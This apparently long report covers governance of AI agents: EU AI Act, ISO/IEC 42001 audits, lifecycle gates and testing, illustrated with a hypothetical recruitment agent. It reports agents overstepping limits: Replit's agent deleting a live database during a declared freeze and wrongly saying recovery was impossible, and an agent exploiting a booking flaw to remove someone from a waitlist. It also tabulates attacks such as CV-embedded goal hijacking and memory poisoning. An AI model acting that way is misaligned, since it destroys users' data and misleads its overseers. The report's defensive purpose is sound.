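Draft EN 18282 will matter most to the software company because it supports Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act. CEN and CENELEC submitted it to enquiry on 7 May 2026, and the catalogue lists its publication date as 12 January 2027. The draft doesn't guarantee complete protection, and a provider may use alternative measures if it can justify them in its documentation.

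The draft treats agents rather briefly. Data poisoning, model poisoning and three other kinds of weakness each have separate passages on the five types of measure, while all threats to generative models share a single clause. A designer can use OWASP's list to look for gaps, as in this table for the recruitment agent:

| OWASP risk | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A CV tells the agent to rank its author first | One application per run, with evidence for each part of the score |
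| Tool misuse | The agent books interviews in a loop | Pause after 20 bookings |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent works under a recruiter's password | Its own expiring token |
| Supply-chain weaknesses | An update to the calendar tool contains malicious code | Fixed versions, with a check before each update |
| Unexpected code execution | An attachment makes the agent run a program | No tool that runs code |
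| Memory and context poisoning | A false note about one applicant affects the next | Software erases the memory after each application |
| Insecure communication between agents | A forged message declares a provisional list final | Signed messages with a status field |
| Cascading failures | A wrong score spreads to other branches | No copying until a recruiter has decided |
| Exploitation of human trust | A confident summary persuades a recruiter not to open the file | The approval screen shows the original records |
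| Rogue agents | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | Tool limits and a stop outside its control |

The list names the risks but doesn't show how likely each is for a given product, so the company still needs the severity and reach ratings from its inventory to decide how to divide its testing time.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company whose platform writes and runs code, deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a freeze and told it to change nothing without permission. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but a rollback recovered it. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case as an example of a capable agent that failed in use.

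No attacker was involved, so better protection against prompt injection would not have helped. Draft EN 18282 would not have covered the deletion either, because it deals with attempts by unauthorised third parties. The freeze was an instruction to the model, while the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete live data. Several measures might have changed the outcome:

| Measure | Likely effect |
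|---|---|
| A clearer instruction | Uncertain, since the agent had already ignored a clear one |
| A more reliable model | Deletion less likely but still possible |
| Approval before destructive commands | Prevention, if Lemkin had understood the request and refused |
| No access to the live database during development | Prevention, whatever the agent tried |
| A tested backup | No prevention, but a quick recovery |

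The requirement that would most reliably have prevented the loss concerns access:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Condition | An agent is developing or testing an application |
| Prevented behaviour | It cannot change or delete anything in the live database |
| Measure | Share of forbidden commands that the live database refuses |
| Threshold | All of 50 different attempts, before the agent starts work and after every change to its access |
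| Evidence | The database's own record of refusals |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the platform |
| Response to failure | Cancel the agent's credentials and investigate before work resumes |

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a similar remedy after the incident, saying the platform would automatically keep development and live databases separate. With this separation, somebody has to move finished changes into the live system, which is work that users choose such platforms partly to avoid. A backup is still necessary because the person or program that moves the changes can also make a mistake. Instructions for restoring the backup should be available outside the agent, so that nobody has to rely on the agent to find out whether recovery is possible.

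The software company faces the same danger when it tests the recruitment agent. A fairness test with 500 pairs of invented applications is harmless if the agent uses a test calendar and mailbox. If a developer connected the test version to the live calendar and mailbox, the agent could fill the interviewers' calendars with interviews for invented applicants, leaving no slots for real ones.

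## Governing the agent from design to retirement

A test result describes the agent on the day of the test. The recruitment agent could pass every test in March and behave differently in June because the AI laboratory has released a new model or a developer has reworded an instruction. To keep enforcing the requirements, the software company and the retailer need lifecycle gates, points at which the agent may not proceed until named people have accepted specified evidence. They also need a way to detect unplanned changes. All figures for the agent are still assumptions.

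### The eight gates

| Gate and question | Evidence required | Who decides | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept: is an agent worth designing? | Purpose, comparison with a fixed workflow, preliminary impact assessment | Head of recruitment and a senior manager | A workflow would do the job as well |
| Design: may developers build it? | Inventory of actions, limits, testable requirements, owners | Head of recruitment and product manager | An action without a limit, or a requirement without a test |
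| Build: is it ready to test? | Configuration record, working action log, permissions enforced in the tools | Product manager and a security engineer who did not build it | A tool accepts one forbidden request |
| Pre-release test: does it meet the requirements? | Results for the exact version awaiting release | Product manager and head of recruitment | One missed threshold |
| Limited release: may it handle real applications? | Trained recruiters, rehearsed stop and rollback, a stop threshold | Head of recruitment | Nobody has time to review the results |
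| Full release: may every branch use it? | Live results, enough reviewers, a signed record of the remaining risk | The senior manager who accepts the risk | Too few cases to judge |
| Change: may a new version replace the old one? | List of affected parts, repeated tests, legal assessment | Product manager and head of recruitment | No way back to the old version |
| Retirement: is it really off? | Open cases handed over, credentials revoked, records archived | Product manager and head of recruitment | One credential still works |

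The design gate can use a rule from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. Nannini and colleagues report that the AEPD's February 2026 guidance warns against combining three things without human oversight: untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. In its first design, the agent read strangers' CVs, handled personal data and sent rejections by itself, so that design would have failed this gate.

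A gate that exists only as a meeting is easy to skip when a launch date is close. The retailer's authorisation server can enforce the gate by issuing tokens only to agent versions with all the required signatures on file. If a manager grants an exception, it should have a reason, a name and an expiry date, after which the server stops issuing tokens.

### Engineers, managers and the board

ISO/IEC 5338 describes the engineering work behind the gates, from inception through development, validation, deployment and operation to retirement. It also includes continuous validation, which checks whether a model still performs well enough in use. The organisation has to set the thresholds and choose who decides. Koch and Wellbrock find the same gap in the management and governance standards, which do not directly specify where software should check an approval threshold or which evidence would let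 someone replay a disputed action.

The planning, operation, evaluation and improvement clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 form a plan-do-check-act cycle for the whole organisation, while the gates cover one agent. If the agent misreads scanned certificates, the software company repairs it and sends the new version through the change gate. In the "act" step, the retailer asks why no test included scans and adds scans to the tests for its other agents. Management reviews often happen only once a year, which is too infrequent to catch a faulty model update in time.

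ISO/IEC 38507, published in 2022, guides boards and other governing bodies. A board can delegate the work but remains accountable for how the organisation uses AI. Its tasks are to evaluate, direct and monitor that use. The retailer's board would evaluate whether an agent should screen applicants at all. It would then direct managers, for instance by ruling that only a recruiter may reject someone and by paying for the recruiters' time. To monitor the agent, it could ask every quarter for the number of wrong rejections found, the selection-rate ratio, the incidents and any exceptions granted at a gate.

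### What can change an agent's behaviour

| What changes | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The laboratory releases a new version | Scoring, fairness, reasons, reliability and hidden instructions |
| Instructions | A developer adds "prefer recent experience" | The same tests, for every step that uses the instruction |
| Tool | A new program extracts text from CVs | Forbidden requests to the tool, a safe stop, and every step that uses its output |
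| Memory | The agent starts to keep notes between applications | Scoring and fairness with memory on and off, and erasure |
| Permissions | The agent may now move calendar entries | Forbidden requests and hidden instructions, after new risk ratings for the action |

The rule behind the last column is to repeat every test whose result could depend on the changed part, directly or through another part. The company should also run a short set of core tests after any change. If nobody knows what depends on the changed part, the company repeats every test.

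This is stricter than the light check that IMDA suggests for a small prompt edit. Adding just "prefer recent experience" could disadvantage everyone who has returned from parental leave. Even reducing the agent's permissions needs a test, because the agent may then be unable to finish ordinary runs.

### Configuration records

To apply the rule, the company has to know exactly what the agent consisted of before and after the change. A configuration record lists the versions of the model, instructions, tools, permission table, memory settings and scoring rules. A baseline is an approved combination of these versions that nobody may edit. If the company changes even one word of an instruction, it creates a new baseline. Recording the baseline's number in the action log is then enough to show which version of the agent handled an application.

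In *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, Quessadda-Vial (2026) compares five commercial platforms for running and monitoring AI applications. All five track prompt versions and record what happens in a run, but none offers a fixed baseline for the whole agent or a model of how its parts depend on one another. Quessadda-Vial, who works at the consultancy PwC, proposes a format that provides both.

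In a simplified version of the method, each part has a level of 0 if it is unaffected, 1 if it needs a check and 2 if it needs a full retest. Software raises each part to the highest level among itself and the parts it depends on, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the program that extracts text from CVs gets a 2, so do the score, the proposal and the letter, while the calendar tool stays at 0. Levels can only rise, so 20 parts can rise at most 40 times in total and the calculation always ends. The order in which the software visits the parts does not affect the result.

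Quessadda-Vial tried the full method on three software frameworks for building agents, using constructed scenarios. The trials show that different agents can share one format, but not that companies using it have fewer failures. The result also depends on someone entering every dependency.

### A model upgrade that fails

When the AI laboratory announces a new version of the recruitment agent's model, the software company repeats all the tests that involve the model. It can skip the tests of forbidden requests, because those requests go straight to the tools.

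| Test | Threshold | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proposal in all five runs, 500 applications | At least 490 | 492 | 496 |
| Wrong rejections among 200 qualified applications per group | Gap of at most 3 percentage points | 13 and 13 | 9 and 11 |
| Which copy did better when 500 paired applications differed | No split that chance would produce less than 5% of the time | 14 to 12 | 10 to 8 |
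| Correct reasons in 60 replies | At least 57 | 58 | 59 |
| Messages to the wrong person in 3,000 runs | None | None | None |
| Forbidden actions in 300 attacks with hidden instructions | None | None | None |

The new version does at least as well as the old one on nearly every measure and meets every threshold, so it goes into limited release. For four weeks, it is due to handle half of all new applications, about 385, and propose about 327 rejections. Recruiters review each proposed rejection in full. They overturn about 1% of the old version's proposals, so at the same rate they would overturn about three of the new version's. The release stops if they overturn nine, which would happen less than 1% of the time at that rate.

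Recruiters overturn the ninth rejection in the third week. In seven of the nine cases, the applicant had attached a certificate in a former surname. The software that hides names replaces only the current one, so the certificate seems to belong to someone else. The old model ignored the mismatch, but the new one reads documents more closely and treats the certificate as missing. Most of the people affected are women who changed their name when they married. The fairness tests missed the fault because the company had removed every name from the test applications, including those on certificates.

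The rollback takes four steps:

1. The company carries out the safe stop it has rehearsed, which also holds the rejections still waiting to go out.
2. It restores the whole old baseline. Restoring the model alone would leave it with instructions that developers had reworded for its successor.
3. The old version scores the affected applications again, and recruiters decide wherever the proposals differ.
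4. Recruiters search the letters already sent. If they normally catch 80% of such errors, about two more applicants have received a wrong rejection.

The company then corrects the software that hides names, adds certificates in former names to its test set and returns to the pre-release gate.

The rollback works only if the old model is still available. Testing took two weeks and the fault appeared in the third week of use, about 35 days after the announcement. The 30 days' notice in the example contract would have run out by then. A contract that keeps both versions available for 90 days would leave time for a proper limited release.

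### When a change is a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment.

| Change | Likely result | Reason |
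|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses among documented tools | Not substantial | The provider foresaw and tested it |
| A model upgrade follows a plan in the original documentation and passes its tests | Probably not substantial | The provider planned it, and compliance is unaffected |
| An unplanned model upgrade makes the agent less accurate for women | Probably substantial | It affects compliance |
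| The agent starts to learn from recruiters' decisions, without an earlier assessment | Probably substantial | Its scoring may move beyond what the provider tested |
| The retailer uses it to select staff for dismissal | Substantial | The purpose has changed |

In an upgrade plan, the company has to state which tests it will repeat and which results it will accept. Writing "we may replace the model" would hardly count as foreseeing the effects of a particular replacement.

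The European Commission's *Blue Guide*, its non-binding guide to EU product law, has a related test for software updates. An update makes a new product if three conditions are met: it changes the original functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard changes or the risk increases, and someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues point out that the test works for separate updates but not for an agent whose behaviour shifts as its memory grows, because there may be no date on which anyone released a changed product.

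### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour that nobody released as an update. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market. They argue that a provider has to show that its system stays within the limits the provider assessed, and that a provider who cannot detect when the agent leaves those limits cannot meet the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after release.

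The argument is sound, but much depends on what "untraceable" means. If it covers any drift that a provider might miss, no agent could comply. The recruitment agent proposes about 700 rejections a month. If drift raised the share of wrong rejections from 1% to 2%, a monthly sample of 100 would contain about two errors instead of one, and the company might not notice for months. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which cannot mean detecting every small change immediately.

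On a narrower reading, the agent's drift is untraceable if the provider has no reasonable means of detecting it. The paper lists the means: regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies; monitoring against the results of the first assessment; automatic alerts when its behaviour changes too much; and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. A provider that takes these measures has a serious case for compliance, even if it cannot explain why the model's decision about a particular applicant changed. With teams of agents, even a careful provider might be unable to prove compliance because, according to Nannini and colleagues, no published tools yet exist for demonstrating conformity when such systems drift.

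In April 2026 they called this the current legal position, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules for recruitment until December 2027. No court has ruled on the argument.

The recruitment agent can avoid most of the problem by design. It erases its memory after each application, uses a fixed model version and cannot add tools. Erasing the memory also helps with data protection, since the AEPD wants agents' memory kept separate for each user, stored for strictly limited periods and easy to erase.

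Results could still drift because the laboratory might alter the model without changing its name, or because applicants might start to send different documents. To tell these causes apart, the company can run the same 500 old applications every month. If the agent's proposal normally changes for about five of them but one month changes for 40, the agent itself has probably changed. If the old applications give the usual results but live rejections rise, the cause is more likely the new applications or a connected system.

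### Monitoring and incident reports

IMDA advises companies to decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. For the recruitment agent, an alert about a run slightly longer than usual could wait for a weekly review. An attempt to open another person's application would halt the agent until someone had investigated. If the agent's credentials were stolen, the retailer would shut it down, and recruiters would screen applications themselves.

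Users may not notice harm to other people. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to book a gym class in Australia. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. In Canada, Meta's Muse agent gave out a seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to visit without the seller's knowledge. In both cases, the person harmed was not the agent's user, so the retailer should let applicants, referees and interviewers, as well as recruiters, report faults.

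Some incidents also have legal deadlines:

- Serious incident under Article 73 of the AI Act: once the high-risk rules apply, the software company must generally report it to the market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights are included. The retailer has to inform the software company immediately.
- Personal data breach: the retailer generally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
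- Security flaw that attackers are already exploiting: since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report it within 24 hours. An agent sold purely as a web service may fall outside that law.

The former-surname fault could be a serious incident if it led to unlawful discrimination. The software company should ask a lawyer at once, because Article 73 allows an incomplete first report but does not pause the reporting deadline for an investigation. Until it has informed the authorities, the company must not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause, so the rollback has to preserve a copy of the failed version.

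### Supplier contracts and retirement

Since the retailer cannot inspect the model, its contract with the software company should cover changes and incidents. Useful terms include a fixed model version, notice of every change to the tools or instructions, a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and the right to stay on the old version until testing is complete. The software company needs matching promises from the laboratory, or it may be unable to keep its own.

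The contract should also cover the agent's retirement, which guidance tends to neglect. The six-phase development framework from Syed and colleagues ends with monitoring. Draft guidelines from Singapore's financial regulator went further, requiring controls from inception to decommissioning, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The regulator issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and the requirements for lifecycle controls take effect two years later, according to Digital Policy Alert.

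For the recruitment agent, retirement should go in this order:

1. Stop new applications from reaching the agent.
2. Give every open application and promised interview to a named recruiter.
3. Revoke all tokens, keys and accounts, including those of the scheduling agent, test versions and the copy kept for rollback.
4. Try each old credential against each tool, and confirm that every request fails.
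5. Delete the agent's memory and any personal data that nobody may keep.
6. Archive the action log and configuration records, and name someone who can still answer complaints.

If the retailer revoked the credentials first, the agent could leave a candidate with an invitation but no calendar entry. The fourth step matters because deleting an account does not always cancel tokens the server has already issued. An applicant may complain months after the retailer retires the agent, and Article 18 of the AI Act requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

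### What companies and agencies report

Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) summarises several case studies from version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, in which organisations describe how they use these controls. GovTech, the agency that develops Singapore's digital public services, introduced coding agents in phases. At first, only its own employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without external tools. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging, monitoring and a safe way to connect approved tools, and tested the guardrails against attacks. It used what it learned to fix technical problems and make approvals less tiring.

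Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for approval by default before it edits files, runs commands, contacts a network or uses external tools. It explains complex commands in plain English. Users can approve some commands in advance, but automated monitoring still sends suspicious ones back to them. Advance approvals change the agent's permissions, so a company using such an agent should include them in its configuration record. Otherwise, two engineers could be running the same version with very different permissions, and the record wouldn't show it.

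In both accounts, organisations describe their own work. IMDA invited organisations to contribute case studies, and a partner at Rajah & Tann contributed to the update, so the firm is not independent of it. An auditor could verify GovTech's initial restrictions and Tencent's default settings fairly easily. The benefits are harder to confirm because the summary gives no incident counts, error rates or comparison with a release without the controls. The test of Singapore's social-assistance agent is better evidence because the testers looked for a fault and reported finding one.

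Dayos, whose help-desk agent also appears in the framework, audits the agent's automatic actions every two weeks. A Dayos press release (2026) presents the case study alongside a product that costs $60,000 a year. Another release (Dayos, 2026) describes the company as "auditable against the new IMDA framework end-to-end", which does not mean that anyone has audited it. Singapore's government is still learning too. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is also reviewing its frameworks as agents become more autonomous.

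### The cost for small firms

Testing the model upgrade takes about 7,300 runs, which cost about $2,900 at the model prices used earlier. Suppose that devising the attacks, checking the reasons and comparing the results also take 70 hours. A small firm with 200 applications a year could read them all in about 33 hours, at ten minutes each, so testing its agent for one upgrade would take more than twice as long as reading a year's applications by hand.

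Buying an agent makes more sense for such a firm, because a provider with 100 customers can spread the 70 hours across them, at 42 minutes each. The customer still has to test its own job requirements and review rejections. A small provider has fewer customers to spread the work across, but it can reduce that work by upgrading less often, removing risky tools or replacing most of the agent with a fixed workflow. Chee reports that Singapore's new starter kit for testing agents includes case studies of how to adapt tests to different uses, which could save a small team some design work.

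Article 17 of the AI Act lets providers scale their quality management to their size, but not below the level of protection the Act requires. Fintech News Singapore reported that draft guidelines from Singapore's financial regulator tied controls to the severity of the AI risks. On that basis, a small lender could run a simple meeting-room agent with few controls but would need much stronger ones for an agent that refuses loans.

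## Audits, certificates and evidence that the standards work

The software company can defend its recruitment agent by claiming to follow ISO/IEC 42001, showing a certificate, or producing a report from outside testers who attacked the agent. It can make the claim without any outside check. A certificate means that auditors have examined how the company manages AI, while a test report covers the agent itself. A buyer, board member or regulator should establish early which of these they have, because a company can truthfully offer one and let people assume it has another. As before, all figures for the recruitment agent are assumptions.

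### How an ISO/IEC 42001 audit works

A private certification body carries out the audit, and an accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of the rules certifiers have to follow. Some come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to audits of every kind of management system, and others from ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. For the software company, an audit would go roughly like this:

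1. The company proposes a scope, meaning the activities and sites that the certificate will cover. The certifier has to make sure that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If another firm runs the model, the company's risk assessment must cover that connection too.
2. In stage 1, the auditors review documents such as the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability. They then judge whether the company is ready for a full audit.
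3. In stage 2, they check whether people do what the documents describe. They interview staff and pick records to follow. For example, they might ask the product manager for the approval of the last model upgrade and trace it back to the test results.
4. They write up their findings. One missing signature would probably be a minor nonconformity, and the certifier can accept a plan to correct it. If nobody had ever assessed the agent's effects on applicants, that would be a major one, which the company has to correct before it gets a certificate.
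5. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to issue the certificate, which normally lasts three years.
6. The auditors return within 12 months for a surveillance audit, a shorter visit that covers part of the system. They come back again in the second year, and a recertification audit follows in the third.

The auditors see only a sample of the records. Suppose the software company made 500 changes to the agent's instructions in a year, and developers skipped the required tests for ten of them. If the auditors examine 25 change records, they have about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. If all 25 are clean, the auditors can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 11%. An audit can therefore reveal that a company routinely ignores its own procedure, but it can easily miss an occasional lapse.

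The certifier also visits only once a year, so a company that releases a new version of its agent every two months may release six between visits. The company must tell the certifier without delay about major changes to its management system, but a new model does not necessarily count as one.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of auditors

ISO/IEC 42006 deals mainly with independence and competence. According to NABCB, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment", and it may not outsource the certification audit. It can teach public courses if they contain only generic information.

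Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training and at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, plus at least one year related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of audit training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. In the case of the unreadable licence certificate, the team should be able to trace one accountant's rejection to the missing rule about documents that fail to open.

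A transitional rule weakens the experience requirement. For up to two years after the year of publication (2025), a lead auditor can count three audits of information security systems in place of three AI audits. A buyer may want to ask how many AI audits the lead auditor has done.

Before the audit, the client must declare any records, source code or data that it will not show the certifier. If the certifier cannot audit the system adequately without them, the audit cannot take place until the client grants access. This matters for the recruitment agent because the evidence about its behaviour is in logs full of personal data, which a company has legitimate reasons to withhold.

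ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, but ISO (2025) published the rules for the bodies that certify organizations against it only in July 2025. Several well-known certificates are therefore older than the rules. *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, a post from the security firm Bright Defense, dates Amazon Web Services' certificate to November 2024 and Anthropic's to January 2025.

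ISO/IEC 42007, which is still a draft, is meant to give a high-level framework and guidance to people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. This would bring assessment closer to the product. Even after publication, someone would have to write a scheme for recruitment agents, with tests and thresholds, before anyone could certify such an agent under it.

### Reading a certificate

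The one-page certificate of Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, shows what a buyer can learn from such a document. Its scope is the use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, as well as consulting and internal processes. It cites version 02 of the statement of applicability, dated 12 March 2026. The auditors were last on site on 2 April, the certifier made its decision a week later, and the first surveillance visit is due by 9 April 2027. The certificate also states that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, a statement that NABCB lists as compulsory.

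An ISO 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, so a vendor that holds one may not advertise an "ISO 42001-certified agent". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The auditors consider whether the management system can help the company meet its legal duties, but they do not audit its legal compliance.

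A certificate's scope deserves the closest reading. The certificate that AWS announced in 2024 covered four named services, and its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. A customer using another AWS service would have to check whether the scope now includes it. The software company behind the recruitment agent might hold a genuine certificate that covers only its customer-support chatbot.

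Buyers can check an accredited certificate's status in CertSearch, a database run by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). CertSearch also alerts buyers when a certifier suspends or withdraws a certificate on their watchlist. If a certificate isn't listed, the buyer can ask the certifier directly, because certifiers must normally disclose a client's certification status and scope on request.

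### Testing one agent, and who pays for it

AIUC-1, the private standard for agents, combines a review of controls with technical tests of the agent. The two certificates answer different questions:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | An agent and the controls around it |
| Main evidence | Documents, interviews and sampled records | Documents and technical tests |
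| Who writes the rules | Experts, with a vote by national standards bodies | A private company |
| Who pays | The audited organisation | The agent's vendor |
| Who else profits | Certifiers, trainers and consultants | Testers, and the publisher, which links certification to insurance |
| What it can miss | Faulty behaviour despite good procedures | Faults outside the tests, or in a customer's own set-up |

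For the retailer, an AIUC-1 test of the agent's resistance to hidden instructions is more informative than a certificate for the vendor's management. But the test covers only the agent as the vendor configured it, so if the retailer later gives the agent access to staff email, the result no longer applies to the system in use.

In both schemes, companies pay for their own examination. An experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why this matters (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Some factories continued to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Others were given randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. The auditors chosen by factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when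 it was really above it. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then cut pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. Accredited certifiers also already face checks that the auditors in the experiment did not. Still, the results suggest that randomly assigning auditors and rechecking their work would make AI audits more believable. A large buyer can get part of the benefit by choosing and paying the tester directly.

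Insurance could have the opposite effect, because an insurer that certifies careless companies may have to pay for their mistakes. But insurers have reason to care only about losses that lead to claims, and rejected applicants who never learn the reason are unlikely to sue. An insurer therefore has more reason to worry about a leaked database than about many unexplained rejections.

### What to request

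These six documents would let the retailer judge most claims about the agent:

| Document | What to look for | Sign of a paper exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate, with its full scope | The scope includes work on this agent | It covers only the vendor's internal use of AI |
| Statement of applicability | Reasons that refer to the company's own products | The same sentence justifies every control |
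| Summary of audit findings | Dates on which the company corrected each one | Corrections consist only of new documents |
| Inventory and risk record for the agent | Its tools, permissions and a named owner | The list omits a tool that appears in the product demonstration |
| Test report for the current version | Thresholds set before the test, with failures shown | The model supplier's benchmark scores |
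| Records of changes and incidents | At least one release delayed or rolled back | Every document dates from the week before the audit |

None of these signs is proof, because a vendor may withhold a full audit report to protect its other customers, and a new product may have no incidents to record.

A live test is harder for a vendor to prepare for than a document review. The retailer can pick a test application at random, ask the vendor to reconstruct the agent's decision from the log, and then ask someone to stop the agent. If the vendor needs three weeks and four departments to do this, it probably can't carry out its written incident plan.

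Board members can ask who last refused to approve a release and what happened next. A market surveillance authority has stronger powers than a buyer. It can require a high-risk system's documentation and logs, so it has little reason to rely on a certificate alone.

### How many organisations hold certificates

Nobody publishes an official count of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 worldwide by mid-2026. That is a weak source, but other evidence also suggests the number is small. The consultancy BCG announced in January 2026 that it was among the first 100. BSI (2026), the British certifier, wrote in April that only a small number of organisations had been certified. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, calls the evidence on adoption thin because accredited certification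 began only in 2024–2025.

For comparison, GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) reports 96,709 valid information security certificates in 2024. ISO 9001, the quality management standard, had 1,474,118. If the estimate of 350 AI management certificates is roughly right, there are about 276 information security certificates for each one.

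The few certified companies include some of the most important suppliers. The think tank CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Many companies therefore build their agents on a certified supplier's model, but the supplier's certificate does not cover their own work. CEPA also expects that large companies will be certified to both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European quality management standard, while small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

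### What companies report about their agents

Surveys suggest that more companies use agents than control them well, though most of the surveys' sponsors sell products or services that address this problem. BSI, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, reports that 26% of respondents say their organisation is taking steps to align with the standard. "Taking steps" could mean anything from reading the standard to booking an auditor.

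In a 2025 survey, *AI agents: The new attack surface*, the research firm Dimensional Research asked 353 IT professionals more directly about agents. It conducted the survey for SailPoint, which sells software that manages access rights. Of the respondents, 82% said their organisation used AI agents, but only 44% had policies to secure them. About half could track the data that agents used or shared, and 80% said their agents had taken unintended actions. The share with a complete inventory, a named owner and a test for each agent was probably well below 44%, because those are harder to put in place than a policy. The survey is more than a year old, and companies have deployed many more agents since, so the percentages may have risen or fallen.

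Observed behaviour is better evidence than survey answers, and one study checked what employers published under a hiring law. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

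The low count does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law lets employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets its definition, and an employer that doesn't use such a tool has nothing to publish. The researchers chose the title because outsiders can't tell which employers broke the law and which had nothing to publish. An audit rule works much better if it requires every company to declare whether it is covered and why.

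### Do certified companies have fewer incidents?

There is little evidence on whether AI standards work. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that report benefits after organisations adopted ISO/IEC 42001. The benefits it mentions are resilience, reputation and customer trust, all of which a company could gain without its AI harming fewer people.

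IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* comes closer to measuring incidents. The Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Thirteen per cent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% figure is weak evidence that access controls prevent breaches without the corresponding share among organisations whose AI was not breached. If 95% of them also lacked the controls, the difference would be trivial. IBM also sells security products, which gives it a commercial interest in the finding.

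A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would also be misleading, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies are careful and have a 5% chance of a serious incident each year, while the other 800 have a 20% chance. Half of the careful companies and 5% of the rest get certified, and certification doesn't change how any of them work. On average, about 9% of certified companies would still have a serious incident each year, compared with about 18% of uncertified ones.

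| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies | 100 | 100 |
| Other companies | 40 | 760 |
| Expected incidents | 5 + 8 = 13 | 5 + 152 = 157 |
| Incident rate | 9.3% | 18.3% |

Certified companies have about half the incident rate, although certification prevented no incidents. A buyer might still find the certificate useful for identifying careful vendors. A regulator who made certification compulsory based on these numbers would be disappointed, because forcing the other 760 companies to get certified would not make them careful.

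Measurement can also make a standard look less effective than it is. A company that introduces an action log and a complaints channel will discover incidents it used to miss, so its incident count may rise even as the harm falls.

Research on older management standards has tried to deal with selection by comparing similar companies:

- ISO 9001, quality. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched adopters in California with similar non-adopters, nearly 1,000 companies in all. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.
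- ISO 14001, environment. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied over 3,000 American facilities with significant air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers allowed for earlier emissions, past compliance and the decision to join.
- ISO/IEC 27001, information security. Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016), in *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance*, found no clear improvement in firms' financial results. The more relevant outcome would be data breaches, which are harder to study because companies do not always detect or disclose them.

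Matching can remove only the differences that researchers can measure. Two factories may have the same size, industry and pollution record, but one has just hired a manager who cares about the environment. If that manager both applies for the certificate and repairs the filters, researchers would attribute some of the manager's effect on pollution to the certificate.

The emissions result is the most encouraging of the three because it concerns harm to outsiders rather than the company's own growth. But it applies only partly to AI. Facilities can measure their emissions, and American regulators already collected the data. An employer has no comparable measure of wrongful rejections unless it creates one using reviews, paired tests and random samples.

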